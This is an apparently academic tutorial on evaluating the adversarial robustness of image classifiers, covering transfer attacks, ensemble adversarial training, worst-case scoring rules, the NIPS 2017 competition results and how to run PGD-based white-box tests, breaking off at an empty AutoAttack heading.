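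Dong and colleagues compare poor transfer to overfitting. The attacker fits an example to one model, just as a developer fits a model to its training data, but wants the example to fool other models too. Most of the improvements resemble techniques for training models to generalize better.

#### Momentum

Dong and colleagues added momentum, so that each step follows a running total of past gradients and not just the latest one:

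$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_\varepsilon\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big\}$$

The total g starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values keeps one unusually large gradient from dominating the total. The factor μ sets how much of the previous total to keep at each step. Transfer was best at about μ = 1, where g is the sum of all the scaled gradients so far. With T steps, the step size is α = ε/T.

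Suppose the scaled gradients for one color value over three steps are +3, −1 and +2. The plain attack moves the value up, down and up, leaving it one step above where it started. With momentum, the running totals are 3, 2 and 4, so the value moves up all three times.

The success rates below are for examples made on Inception v3 at 16/255. The defended target is Inception-ResNet v2 after ensemble adversarial training.

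| Attack | Inception v3 itself | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | Defended Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| Plain, ten steps | 100.0% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| Momentum, ten steps | 100.0% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

Dong and colleagues showed that momentum makes successive steps point in more similar directions, which fits their account. But they also mention that steadier steps produce a larger perturbation overall, as in the example of the single color value, so some of the gain may come from using more of the budget.

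#### Random resizing and shifting

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) introduced an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image, with some probability such as one half, before computing each gradient. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the image, so it is less likely to rely on a quirk of the surrogate at one exact size and position.

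Several later attacks replaced resizing with other random changes and reported better results. Zhao and colleagues point out that some of these attacks averaged the gradient over several altered copies of the image at every step, while the resizing attack used one. When they gave five such attacks the same number of copies, random resizing and padding always did best. The newest of the five, which mixes in images from other classes, transferred very poorly.

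A related attack approximates the average gradient over slightly shifted copies of the image by blurring a single gradient, which avoids computing one for each copy. It works particularly well against adversarially trained models. In tests by Wu and colleagues, images made with this attack on ResNet-152 fooled the defended Inception-ResNet v2 38.2% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the momentum attack.

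#### Gradients through skip connections

Wu and colleagues changed how the gradient passes through the surrogate. Many image classifiers, including ResNets and DenseNets, consist of blocks with skip connections. In a ResNet, each block computes something from its input and adds the result back to that input, so that z_{i+1} = z_i + f_{i+1}(z_i). On the way back, the gradient picks up a factor from each of the L blocks, with a 1 for the skip connection and a derivative for the computation. The attack multiplies only the derivative by a number γ between 0 and 1:

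$$\nabla_x L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_L}\,\prod_{i=0}^{L-1}\left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{\partial f_{i+1}}{\partial z_i}\right)\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}$$

At γ = 0.5, a gradient path through the computations of three blocks has one eighth of its original weight, while a path that skips all three keeps its full weight. Wu and colleagues think the skip connections carry simpler image features, which different models share. Against an Inception v3 target, this reweighting raised the attack success rate from 36.0% to 65.5% for examples made on DenseNet-201 and from 26.6% to 44.8% for those made on ResNet-152. It needs no extra computation but works only on surrogates with skip connections.

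#### Several surrogates at once

To attack several models together, Dong and colleagues average their logits, the class scores before a model turns them into probabilities:

$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k(x), \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

The attack then computes one loss and one gradient from the average. Examples made with momentum on one of three surrogates fooled Inception v3 between 53.6% and 69.8% of the time, while those made on all three together fooled it 87.9% of the time. Averaging the probabilities or the losses instead gave success rates of 83.3% and 81.9%, respectively.

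All these changes can be combined in one attack. Wu and colleagues crafted adversarial examples on DenseNet-201 and tested them on Inception v3. The basic multi-step attack succeeded 36.0% of the time. Adding momentum raised the success rate to 59.6%, then random resizing raised it to 76.7%, and the skip-connection change raised it to 85.7%.

### Ensemble Adversarial Training

Tramèr and colleagues used only one of these methods in their test, attacking several surrogates at once. They were responding to an earlier team that had adversarially trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with a single-step attack, which takes much less computation than a multi-step one. The model withstood single-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Since multi-step examples seldom transferred, the earlier team concluded that attackers without the model's weights would have little success.

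Adversarial training is supposed to minimize the worst loss within the budget. With a single-step attack, it minimizes the loss only at the one point that the attack finds. A model can do this by becoming robust, or by changing its gradients so that the attack finds a bad point:

$$L\big(f(x^{\text{single-step}}),y\big) \;\ll\; \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)$$

Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum. The training loss is low, but dangerous examples remain within the budget.

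Their measurements on the adversarially trained Inception v3 fit this account. The single-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a strong multi-step attack found on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained model's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary model's, so they hadn't disappeared, but they pointed the wrong way.

The small random step that exposed this model's gradient masking raised its white-box error to 64.8%, while two gradient steps raised it only to 58.3%. The model's gradient close to the image was therefore less useful to the attack than a random direction.

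In ensemble adversarial training, the developer makes some of the training examples on other models whose weights stay fixed, so the model in training can't lower its loss by weakening them. Half of the images in each batch are adversarial, and they come from either the model in training or one of the fixed models. Inception v3 took 280 passes through the data to train this way, compared with 187 for the earlier model.

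Tramèr and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect protection against new attackers. With high probability,

$$\text{loss}_{\text{future}} \;\le\; \text{loss}_{\text{train}} + \text{disc} + c_N$$

where c_N shrinks as the number of training examples N grows. The term disc measures how much the future attacks differ from the training attacks. It is small if attacks of both kinds would separate robust models from weak ones in much the same way. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the assumption that future attacks won't be much stronger, and nobody can calculate disc for an attack that doesn't exist yet.

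For the test, they held out Inception v4, a 50-layer ResNet v1 and a 101-layer ResNet v2. They ran five attacks on each hold-out model and on an ensemble of the three, for a total of 20 attacks. Two of the five were single-step attacks, one added a random step first, and two were multi-step attacks. The table gives error rates at a budget of 16/256, and its last column gives the error rate for whichever of the 20 attacks caused the most errors.

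| Model and training | Clean | White-box, single step | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, single-step adversarial training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble training with two fixed models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble training with three fixed models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
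| Inception-ResNet v2, single-step adversarial training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble training with two fixed models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

With single-step adversarial training, both networks made more errors under the worst transfer attack than under the white-box attack, so the white-box attack had missed some adversarial examples.

The best ensemble-trained model had a worst transfer error of 27.0%, less than seven points above its clean error. Adding a third fixed model for Inception v3 barely reduced the error under transfer attacks (33.4% instead of 34.0%) and left the model much weaker against the white-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues infer that the benefit comes mainly from making examples on models that training can't influence, and less from using a variety of models. Ensemble training didn't protect the models from better white-box attacks, which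 did about as well as before when they started with a random step.

The results on handwritten digits were less consistent. For one network design, training with three fixed models cut the worst transfer error from 29.3% to 14.5%. For another, training with a single fixed model raised it from 32.5% to 38.6%.

In hindsight, the attacks were the weak part of the test. The strongest of the 20 were single-step, because the random first step and the extra iterations both made examples transfer less well. Examples made on the ensemble of hold-outs were no stronger than those made on one hold-out at a time. Dong and colleagues saw something similar on the defended Inception-ResNet v2, where a single-step attack succeeded 6.4% of the time from six surrogates and 4.8% to 7.5% of the time from one. Adding surrogates helped against this target only once the attack used momentum and more steps. It then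 succeeded 23.3% of the time from six surrogates, compared with 15.7% from the best single surrogate.

### What later attacks did to these models

The defended Inception-ResNet v2 won the first round of a 2017 competition and then became a standard target. Its record over the next five years, at practically the same budget, was as follows:

| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest of the original 20 (2017) | Three hold-outs, separately and together | about 8.5% |
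| Momentum, from Dong and colleagues (2017) | Six models, two of them with the same defense | 23.3% |
| Skip connections and shifting, from Wu and colleagues (2020) | Three undefended models | 77.8% |
| Several methods combined (2022) | Four undefended models | 97.6% |

The 8.5% is an estimate, calculated by dividing the 6.8 points of extra error by the 79.8% of images that the model classified correctly before the attack. The other three studies started from images that some or all of their models classified correctly.

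The attack in the last row comes from *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022). They noticed that momentum is unreliable in the first few steps because it is based on few gradients. Their attack therefore takes five trial steps of ten times the normal size, returns to the original image, and starts again with the accumulated momentum. The version in the table also resizes, shifts and dims the image and averages gradients from nearby points.

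Other defenses that had done well in transfer tests fared no better. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) reports an average attack success rate of 82% against eight of them. The attack used four undefended models as surrogates and did not rely on knowledge of how the defenses worked.

An evaluator should hold out attack algorithms as well as surrogate models, using some attacks that the developer never trained or tuned against. The defended Inception-ResNet v2 had trained on examples from an ordinary Inception v3, yet Wang, Chen and colleagues fooled it 74.9% of the time with examples made on Inception v3 alone. The defense had learned to resist single-step examples from that network, which gave little protection against a better attack on the same design. A rule that holds out only surrogates wouldn't have caught this weakness.

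Tramèr and colleagues accepted the new results in a note added to their paper in April 2020. They say that their best model's accuracy falls to 22% under the attack by Wu and colleagues. That figure matches the 77.8% success rate that Wu and colleagues measured on images that all their surrogates classified correctly. Accuracy on randomly chosen images would probably be lower still.

According to the note, ensemble adversarial training still gives some protection against these attacks, but adversarial training with multi-step attacks now gives better white-box and transfer robustness. The note also mentions a surprising later finding that single-step training can produce similar white-box robustness if the developer adds a random first step, chooses the step size carefully and stops training early.

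Later tests support the switch to stronger adversarial training. Wang, Chen and colleagues used their four surrogates to attack newer adversarially trained models. A version of their attack that fooled the defended Inception-ResNet v2 on 97.4% of images fooled a newer ResNet-101 on only 30.9% and a Swin transformer on 25.2%.

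## Combining many attacks into one worst-case score

A transfer test usually produces many adversarial versions of each image. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, made 20 in their ImageNet test. The target model may classify some versions of an image correctly and others incorrectly, so the evaluator needs a rule for combining its answers into one score. The choice of rule can change the score by tens of points.

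### Three rules and their order

Suppose an evaluator runs m attacks on N images, counting each surrogate-algorithm pair as a separate attack. Let c_{i,a} be 1 if the target correctly classifies attack a's version of image i, and 0 otherwise.

The average over attacks is the share of all the adversarial examples that the target gets right:

$$R_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{i,a}$$

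The per-attack worst case is the target's accuracy under whichever single attack lowers it the most:

$$R_{\text{attack}} = \min_{a}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_{i,a}$$

The per-example worst case is the share of images on which the target withstands every attack:

$$R_{\text{example}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{a}\, c_{i,a}$$

The per-example score is never above the per-attack score. For any image i and attack b, the minimum of c_{i,a} over all attacks a is at most c_{i,b}. Averaging over the images shows that the per-example score is at most the target's accuracy under b. This is true for every b, including the attack with the lowest accuracy, which gives the per-attack score. The per-attack score is never above the average, because the lowest of several numbers can't exceed their mean.

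If every attack respects the perturbation budget, none of the three scores can be lower than true robust accuracy on the same images:

$$R_{\text{true}} \;\le\; R_{\text{example}} \;\le\; R_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; R_{\text{average}}$$

The per-example score is therefore the closest of the three to true robust accuracy. It equals the per-attack score only if one attack fools the target on every image where any other attack succeeds.

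The table below shows how far apart the scores can be, with five images and three attacks.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Withstands all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | yes |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | no |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | no |
| 4 | wrong | right | right | no |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
| Accuracy | 40% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

The target classifies 9 of the 15 adversarial examples correctly, so its average accuracy is 60%. Its per-attack worst case is 40%, under attack A. Its per-example worst case is 20%, because it classifies only image 1 correctly under every attack.

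Attack C is the weakest, and it breaks only one image, which A and B also break. Removing C would leave the two worst-case scores unchanged but lower the average from 60% to 50%. A developer could raise the average just by adding weak attacks to the test.

If a paper gives only the accuracy under each attack, readers can still calculate limits on the per-example score. If the accuracies under two attacks are 90% and 85%, the target fails on 10% and 15% of images. It therefore fails under at least one attack on 15% to 25% of images, and the per-example score lies between 75% and 85%. With 20 attacks, the limits are usually too wide to be useful. The best ensemble-trained model in the test by Tramèr and colleagues had a worst transfer error of 27.0%. None of the 20 attacks fooled it more often than that, but the share of images on which at least one attack succeeded could be higher.

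### The case for per-example scoring

Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-example rule and call it "strictly more useful" than per-attack reporting. They give the rule in two forms that don't agree, so the formula above follows their explanation in words. They also state the advice in terms of attack success rates, where the minimum becomes a maximum because an image counts as broken if any attack breaks it.

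One of their reasons is that it settles comparisons between defenses. Researchers often find that one defense does better against attack X and another does better against attack Y, which doesn't establish which is more robust. Suppose the accuracies are as follows:

| Defense | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 40% |
| Second | 45% | 55% |

The second defense scores higher under the per-attack rule, 45% to 40%. But per-example scoring could reverse this ranking, depending on which images each attack breaks. If Y breaks every image of the first defense that X breaks, that defense withstands both attacks on 40% of images. If X and Y break entirely different images of the second defense, together they break all of them (55% plus 45%), so its per-example score is 0%.

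Such large differences may be uncommon. Carlini and colleagues remark that the result for the worst single attack is often very close to the per-example score. This is likely when the attacks are similar and one is stronger than the rest. The two scores are less likely to be close when the attacks come from very different surrogates, each of which may share different weaknesses with the target. An evaluator who keeps the result for each image can compare the two scores without running more attacks.

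### The NIPS 2017 competition

The largest public test of these rules took place in 2017 at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Google Brain invited teams to submit attacks and defenses, then ran them against each other on 5,000 secret images. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the organizers' report, lists 107 defenses, 91 non-targeted attacks (meant to cause any wrong answer) and 65 targeted attacks (meant to cause a particular wrong answer) in the final round.

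The organizers ranked the defenses by their average over attacks. Afterwards they also computed the per-attack worst case.

| Final rank | Team | Average | Per-attack worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
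| 56 | Baseline from Tramèr and colleagues | 77.3% | 1.9% |

At least one attack reduced the accuracy of the winning defense, the image-cleaning network HGD, to 11.8%. Under the per-attack rule, the 24th-place defense would have won, with at least 53.6% accuracy against each attack.

Averaging hid the winner's weakness because there were so many attacks. The winner's 691,044 correct answers were 95.3% of 725,000, so 145 attacks counted toward the score after the organizers left out those that crashed or ran out of time. Without the attack that cut its accuracy to 11.8%, the winner's average would have been about 95.9%, only about 0.6 points higher. Many of the 145 were also easy to withstand because they were targeted attacks, which the organizers describe as much weaker than non-targeted ones.

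The average also depends on which attacks are entered. The baseline in the last row is the defended Inception-ResNet v2, which ranked first of 70 defenses in the first development round. Its average then was 95.3%, by coincidence the same as the eventual winner's. Tramèr and colleagues then released its weights, so other teams could attack it directly. In the final round, with different images and better attacks, its average was 77.3% and its worst result was 1.9%. The TSAIL team's non-targeted attack used the released model as one of its surrogates, so the baseline's final scores aren't purely transfer scores.

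The 53.6% also needs some caution. According to Tramèr and colleagues, this defense randomly perturbs each image before passing it to the same released model. Some of the attacks were white-box attacks on that model, but they probably didn't target the random step, so the result doesn't show that the defense would withstand an adaptive attack. The organizers didn't publish per-example scores, and the share of images on which this defense withstood all 145 attacks may have been well below 53.6%.

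The scores also mix several budgets. For each batch of 100 images, the organizers drew the budget at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. They then moved any pixel that exceeded the budget back within it before showing the images to the defenses. Without this check, one attack among 145 that exceeded the budget would barely change an average, but it could determine the entire worst-case score.

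### Scoring by distance in 2018

The following year's competition, the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, measured how far an attacker had to change an image. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which presents the method behind the winning entry, describes the scoring. Each defense faced the five best non-targeted attacks on small images from 200 classes, and its score was the smallest perturbation that made it fail. The paper reports results as a mean ℓ2 distance, a measure of the overall size of the change. If d_{i,a} is the size of the perturbation that attack a needs on image i, this amounts to

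$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_a\, d_{i,a}$$

On this account, the challenge also took the worst case for each example, but it measured distances instead of counting right and wrong answers. Each image's score was the smallest change that any attack needed, so a weak attack couldn't raise a defense's result as it could if the attacks were averaged. The winner's mean distance was 11.41% higher than the runner-up's, among about 2,000 submissions.

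Scoring by distance avoids choosing a budget, but a mean distance doesn't determine accuracy at any given budget. Suppose one defense fails at distances of 1 and 9 on two images, and another fails at 5 on both. Both have a mean distance of 5, but at a budget of 3 the first has 50% accuracy and the second has 100%. The 2018 results therefore can't be converted into accuracies or compared with those from 2017. The defended models in the challenge also returned their predicted labels, which a pure transfer attacker never sees.

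### When a paper's rule is unclear

Even papers that use the same surrogates can be hard to compare. *DVERGE* (2020) trains an ensemble whose members have different weaknesses, and counts an image as correct only if the ensemble withstands all 30 adversarial versions of it. *TRS* (2021), another method for training ensembles, uses the same kind of surrogates, which are three undefended ensembles of three, five and eight networks. However, it makes only 18 versions of each image, by running PGD from three random starts with two losses on each surrogate.

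*TRS* gives two conflicting descriptions of its scoring. It first counts an image as successfully attacked if any of the 18 attempts works, which is the per-example rule. In the next sentence, it defines robust accuracy as the number of unsuccessful attempts divided by the number of all attacks, which, read literally, is an average over attempts. An ensemble that classified 17 of the 18 versions of every image correctly would score 0% by the first rule and 94.4% by the second.

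The results suggest that *TRS* used the first rule. Its appendix tests the same ensembles on CIFAR-10 against three stronger transfer attacks, one at a time, with a single surrogate ensemble. At a budget of 0.05 the accuracies were:

| Defended ensemble | 18 PGD attempts | Stronger attacks, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GAL, an earlier method | 11.3% | 29.2% to 36.2% |
| DVERGE | 14.4% | 32.4% to 38.3% |
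| TRS | 45.5% | 45.1% to 50.0% |

The 14.4% for DVERGE seems more likely to be the share of images that survived all 18 attempts than an average over attempts. An average that low would mean ordinary PGD was much more effective than attacks designed to transfer better. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the 18 attempts also used larger surrogates.

The published figures in the two papers aren't comparable under either reading. An average over attempts would be higher than a per-example score on the same data. If *TRS* did use the per-example rule, an ensemble had to classify each image correctly under only 18 attempts, compared with 30 in *DVERGE*, and the 30 included random resizing and the skip-connection attack. Comparing the ensembles within *TRS* is safer because they were all tested against the same attempts. At a budget of 0.03, the TRS ensemble's accuracy was 65.8% and the DVERGE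 ensemble's was 49.8%, although the TRS ensemble was less accurate on clean images (86.7% compared with 91.9%).

### The number and variety of attacks

Adding an attack can lower a worst-case score but never raise it. A defense tested against five attacks may therefore look better than an equally robust one tested against 50. Anyone comparing two worst-case scores should check that the evaluators used the same attacks, surrogates and numbers of random starts.

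Each new attack lowers the score only by breaking images that the earlier attacks missed. Carlini and colleagues warn against running many nearly identical attacks, such as the basic multi-step attack and PGD, which differ only in that PGD starts from a random point. An evaluator learns more by running one of these and an attack of another kind.

Recomputing the per-example score after each added attack can indicate whether more attacks would lower it further. If the last ten attacks together lower it by only half a point, more attacks of the same kind will probably have little effect. But a different kind may still lower it a lot, as later attacks did for the best model of Tramèr and colleagues.

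### Randomized defenses

A defense that draws random numbers for each input may get an adversarial example right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so the per-example rule can score it far below its accuracy under any single attack. Suppose such a defense has a 95% chance of correctly classifying any adversarial example, independently each time. Its accuracy under each attack will be about 95%, but its chance of getting all 18 versions of an image right is 0.95^18, or about 40%. With 30 versions, the chance is about 21%.

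Some of this drop may come from repeated testing rather than from the attacks. If the defense classifies an unaltered image correctly 98% of the time, it will get all 30 copies of that image right only 55% of the time. An evaluator can measure this effect by submitting each clean image as many times as there are attacks and counting the images the defense always gets right.

Whether these chance failures should count depends on the threat model. An attacker who can keep trying will benefit from them, so they belong in the score. An attacker with only one attempt won't. For that attacker, the evaluator can submit each adversarial example many times and record r_{i,a}, the share of trials that the target gets right. The score is then the average over images of the lowest r_{i,a}:

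$$R_{\text{one try}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_a\, r_{i,a}$$

The lowest of many noisy accuracy estimates tends to be too low when each estimate comes from only a few trials. To avoid this, the evaluator can use one set of trials to pick the worst attack on each image and a fresh set to measure accuracy under that attack.

In the 2017 competition, the randomized defense in 24th place classified each adversarial example once. Its score of 53.6% is a reasonable estimate of its accuracy against an attacker who uses the same attack and has one attempt. A per-example worst-case score over 145 attacks would have been lower partly by chance.

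### Images the target already gets wrong

Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an adversarial example counts when the target misclassified the original image. *TRS* uses both conventions. Its 65.8% for the TRS ensemble covers all test images, while its 94.9% for TRS combined with adversarial training, at the same budget, covers only images that the model classifies correctly before the attack. The real improvement is smaller than the 29-point difference because the second figure excludes images that the model misclassifies without an attack.

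The choice of test images can have a similar effect. The 2017 organizers labeled their images with an existing classifier and kept labels that people had checked, which favored images that are easy for classifiers. The baseline's clean accuracy was 97.9% on the competition's images and 79.8% on ordinary ImageNet images.

In transfer tests, a perturbation made on a surrogate can accidentally push a misclassified image back into the right class. If this happened under every attack, the per-example rule would count the image as correct, even though an attacker could succeed by leaving it unaltered. An evaluator can prevent this by including the unaltered image as one of the attacks. The per-example score then can't exceed clean accuracy.

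### Sampling error

The number of test images limits how precisely any of these scores can be measured. For a score R on N randomly chosen images, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{N}}$$

The standard error of a 50% score on 1,000 images is about 1.6 percentage points. With the 5,000 images in the 2017 final, the standard error is at most 0.7 points, far too small to explain the difference between 11.8% and 53.6%.

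Running more attacks doesn't reduce this error. Thirty adversarial versions of each of 1,000 images make 30,000 examples, but the per-example score is still an average of 1,000 results, one per image.

Testing two defenses on the same images makes it easier to tell them apart. Suppose both score close to 50% on 1,000 images and differ by four points. If each was tested on separate images, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so the gap could easily be chance. If both were tested on the same images, and only the first succeeds on 80 of them and only the second on 40, the gap is still four points but the standard error is only about 1.1, because both defenses get the same result on the other 880. The evaluator needs the result for each image to calculate this.

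The formula covers only the variation from the choice of images. Attacks with random starting points add a little more. *TRS* repeated several white-box attacks ten times with different random seeds, and the standard deviation of the accuracy was always below 0.3 points. Retraining the defense can also change its score, so *DVERGE* averages its results over three training runs.

### Whether any real attacker matches the score

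The per-example rule gives the attacker credit for an image if any attack works on it. Critics can object that this is unrealistic, because a real attacker doesn't know beforehand which attack will work. In the 2017 competition, the top non-targeted attack fooled defenses 78.2% of the time on average, but 13.6% of the time against the defense that resisted it best. For every attack, there was at least one defense that it fooled no more than about 34% of the time.

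The three rules correspond to different attackers. The average is the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks an attack at random and tries once. The per-attack worst case is the accuracy against one who knows which attack works best overall and uses it on every image. The per-example worst case is the accuracy against one who either chooses the right attack for each image or tries them all.

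Many attackers can try more than once. If s_i of the m attacks fool the target on image i, and an attacker submits k different ones chosen at random, the target's expected accuracy is

$$R_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\binom{m-s_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

With k = 1 this is the average over attacks, and with k = m it is the per-example worst case. For the five images in the first table, it gives an accuracy of 60% after one attempt, 40% after two and 20% after three. An attacker who used attack A and then B would lower accuracy to 20% after only two attempts.

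An attacker can also choose well without querying the target, by testing several adversarial examples on spare surrogates and submitting the one that fools the most. This won't always find the example that works, since some successes depend on quirks of the target. But one attacker could easily run most of the 30 versions in a test such as *DVERGE*'s, because they are the same few methods with a different random start or loss.

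The objection is strongest for systems that catch attackers after one failed attempt, such as the login checks that Sitawarin and colleagues had in mind when they scored PubDef by its per-attack worst case. It is much weaker for a photo-sharing site that allows ten uploads, and it doesn't apply when the goal is to estimate true robust accuracy, which assumes the best possible perturbation for every image. If evaluators publish the result for every image under every attack, readers can calculate the score for the number of attempts their own attackers would get.

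## Running the white-box test

A white-box test starts with a standard gradient attack on the target itself. The evaluator then checks that the attack has converged, adds attacks of other kinds, and designs an attack that targets whatever the defense changes. As in a transfer test, the evaluator combines the results by taking the worst case for each example.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual first attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats the same small move as the plain multi-step attack from transfer tests, but starts from a random point within the budget. Let B be the set of allowed images, in which every value lies within ε of the original and between 0 and 1. The attack picks a random x_0 in B and then repeats

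$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y))\big)$$

Here f is now the target, L is the loss and α is the step size. Proj_B returns the nearest image in B. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it moves any value outside its allowed range to the nearest end of that range. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attack steps along the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, instead of using its signs.

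Suppose an image has two pixels, with values 0.50 and 0.01, and the budget is ε = 0.03. The first pixel may lie between 0.47 and 0.53, and the second between 0 and 0.04. There are two classes, and the target's score for the correct one exceeds its score for the other by

$$m = 2.08 - 4x_1 + 2x_2$$

The target is right as long as m is positive. If the attack uses the loss L = −m, the gradient is (4, −2), so the attack raises the first pixel and lowers the second. With α = 0.02, one step looks like this:

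| Stage | First pixel | Second pixel | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Random start | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| After the step | 0.54 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| After projection | 0.53 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

Both pixels move by 0.02 because the attack uses only the signs of the gradient. The projection then halves each move, but m is still negative, so the attack succeeds.

In a real network the gradient changes from point to point, so the attack needs many steps and can end up in different places from different starts. Carlini and colleagues note that at least ten random starts have proved effective.

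*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses typical current settings. It runs PGD for 20 and for 100 steps at ε = 8/255, with a step size of ε/10. Twenty steps of that size are just enough to move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other.

### Choosing the loss

PGD raises whatever loss the evaluator gives it, and a poor choice can make a weak model look robust. The default is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the target gives the correct class. If z_i is the target's score for class i, the gradient of cross-entropy is

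$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the target is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so the gradient nearly vanishes. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's score is 5 higher. The other class then has a probability of about 0.7%. If the developer multiplies all scores by 100, the predictions stay the same, but the gap grows to 500 and the other class's probability falls to about 10^−217. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

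Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. It had 81.30% clean accuracy, and a cross-entropy attack lowered that only to 79.67%. The same type of attack with a different loss, aimed at specific wrong classes, lowered it to 41.16%. Dividing the model's scores by a constant also made ordinary PGD much more effective.

Another weakness of cross-entropy is that a higher loss doesn't always mean a better attack. For example, if the first of three classes is correct and the target model gives them probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, it answers correctly and the loss is 0.92. If the probabilities are 45%, 55% and 0%, it answers incorrectly, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would select the first input, even though it doesn't cause an error.

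A margin loss avoids this by comparing the correct class with its strongest rival:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -z_y + \max_{i\neq y} z_i$$

It is positive exactly when the target is wrong. Multiplying the scores by a constant still changes its size, though, so extreme scaling could in principle cause trouble here too. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by another difference between scores. In their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores:

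$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

For scores of 6, 4 and 1, with the first class correct, the DLR loss is −2/5 = −0.4, and it stays the same if the developer multiplies every score by 100. Across 43 models, the same attack left an average accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. On individual models, the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than five points better.

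A targeted loss raises the score of one chosen wrong class. An attack that tries several wrong classes in turn often finds examples that an untargeted attack misses, even though causing any mistake should be easier than causing a particular one. Croce and Hein compared a targeted version of the DLR attack, run on nine target classes, with five random restarts of the untargeted version. The targeted version was stronger on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, in one case lowering accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%. On handwritten digits, the untargeted version was usually stronger.

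### Checking that the attack has converged

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps. If the success rate rises, the attack hadn't converged, and the evaluator should keep adding steps until a plot of success against steps levels off. With perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, although one earlier study needed a million. Few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000, so saving computation is a poor reason to stop early.

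An attack can pass the doubling test and still be weak. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven different step sizes on several robust models. The loss tended to level off below the value that a better attack reached. A flat curve means only that more steps of the same kind won't help. An attack whose gradient is zero also produces a flat curve, because it never moves. The evaluator should also vary the step size, loss and starting points.

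Plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget ε exposes some of these failures. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so accuracy should never rise as ε grows. With no limit on the change, accuracy should reach 0%, because the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. If the curve levels off well above zero, the attack is failing.

With PGD, the evaluator needs a separate run for each budget, or a search for the smallest budget that works on each image. Other attacks look for the smallest successful perturbation directly, so one run gives the whole curve. The best known, by Carlini and Wagner, maximizes

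$$L(f(x'),y) - \lambda\,\|x'-x\|$$

and searches for the value of λ that gives the smallest successful change. Suppose such an attack needs changes of 1, 3, 6, 10 and 20 255ths to fool the target on five images. Measured accuracy is then 60% at a budget of 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 0% at 20/255.

### AutoAttack

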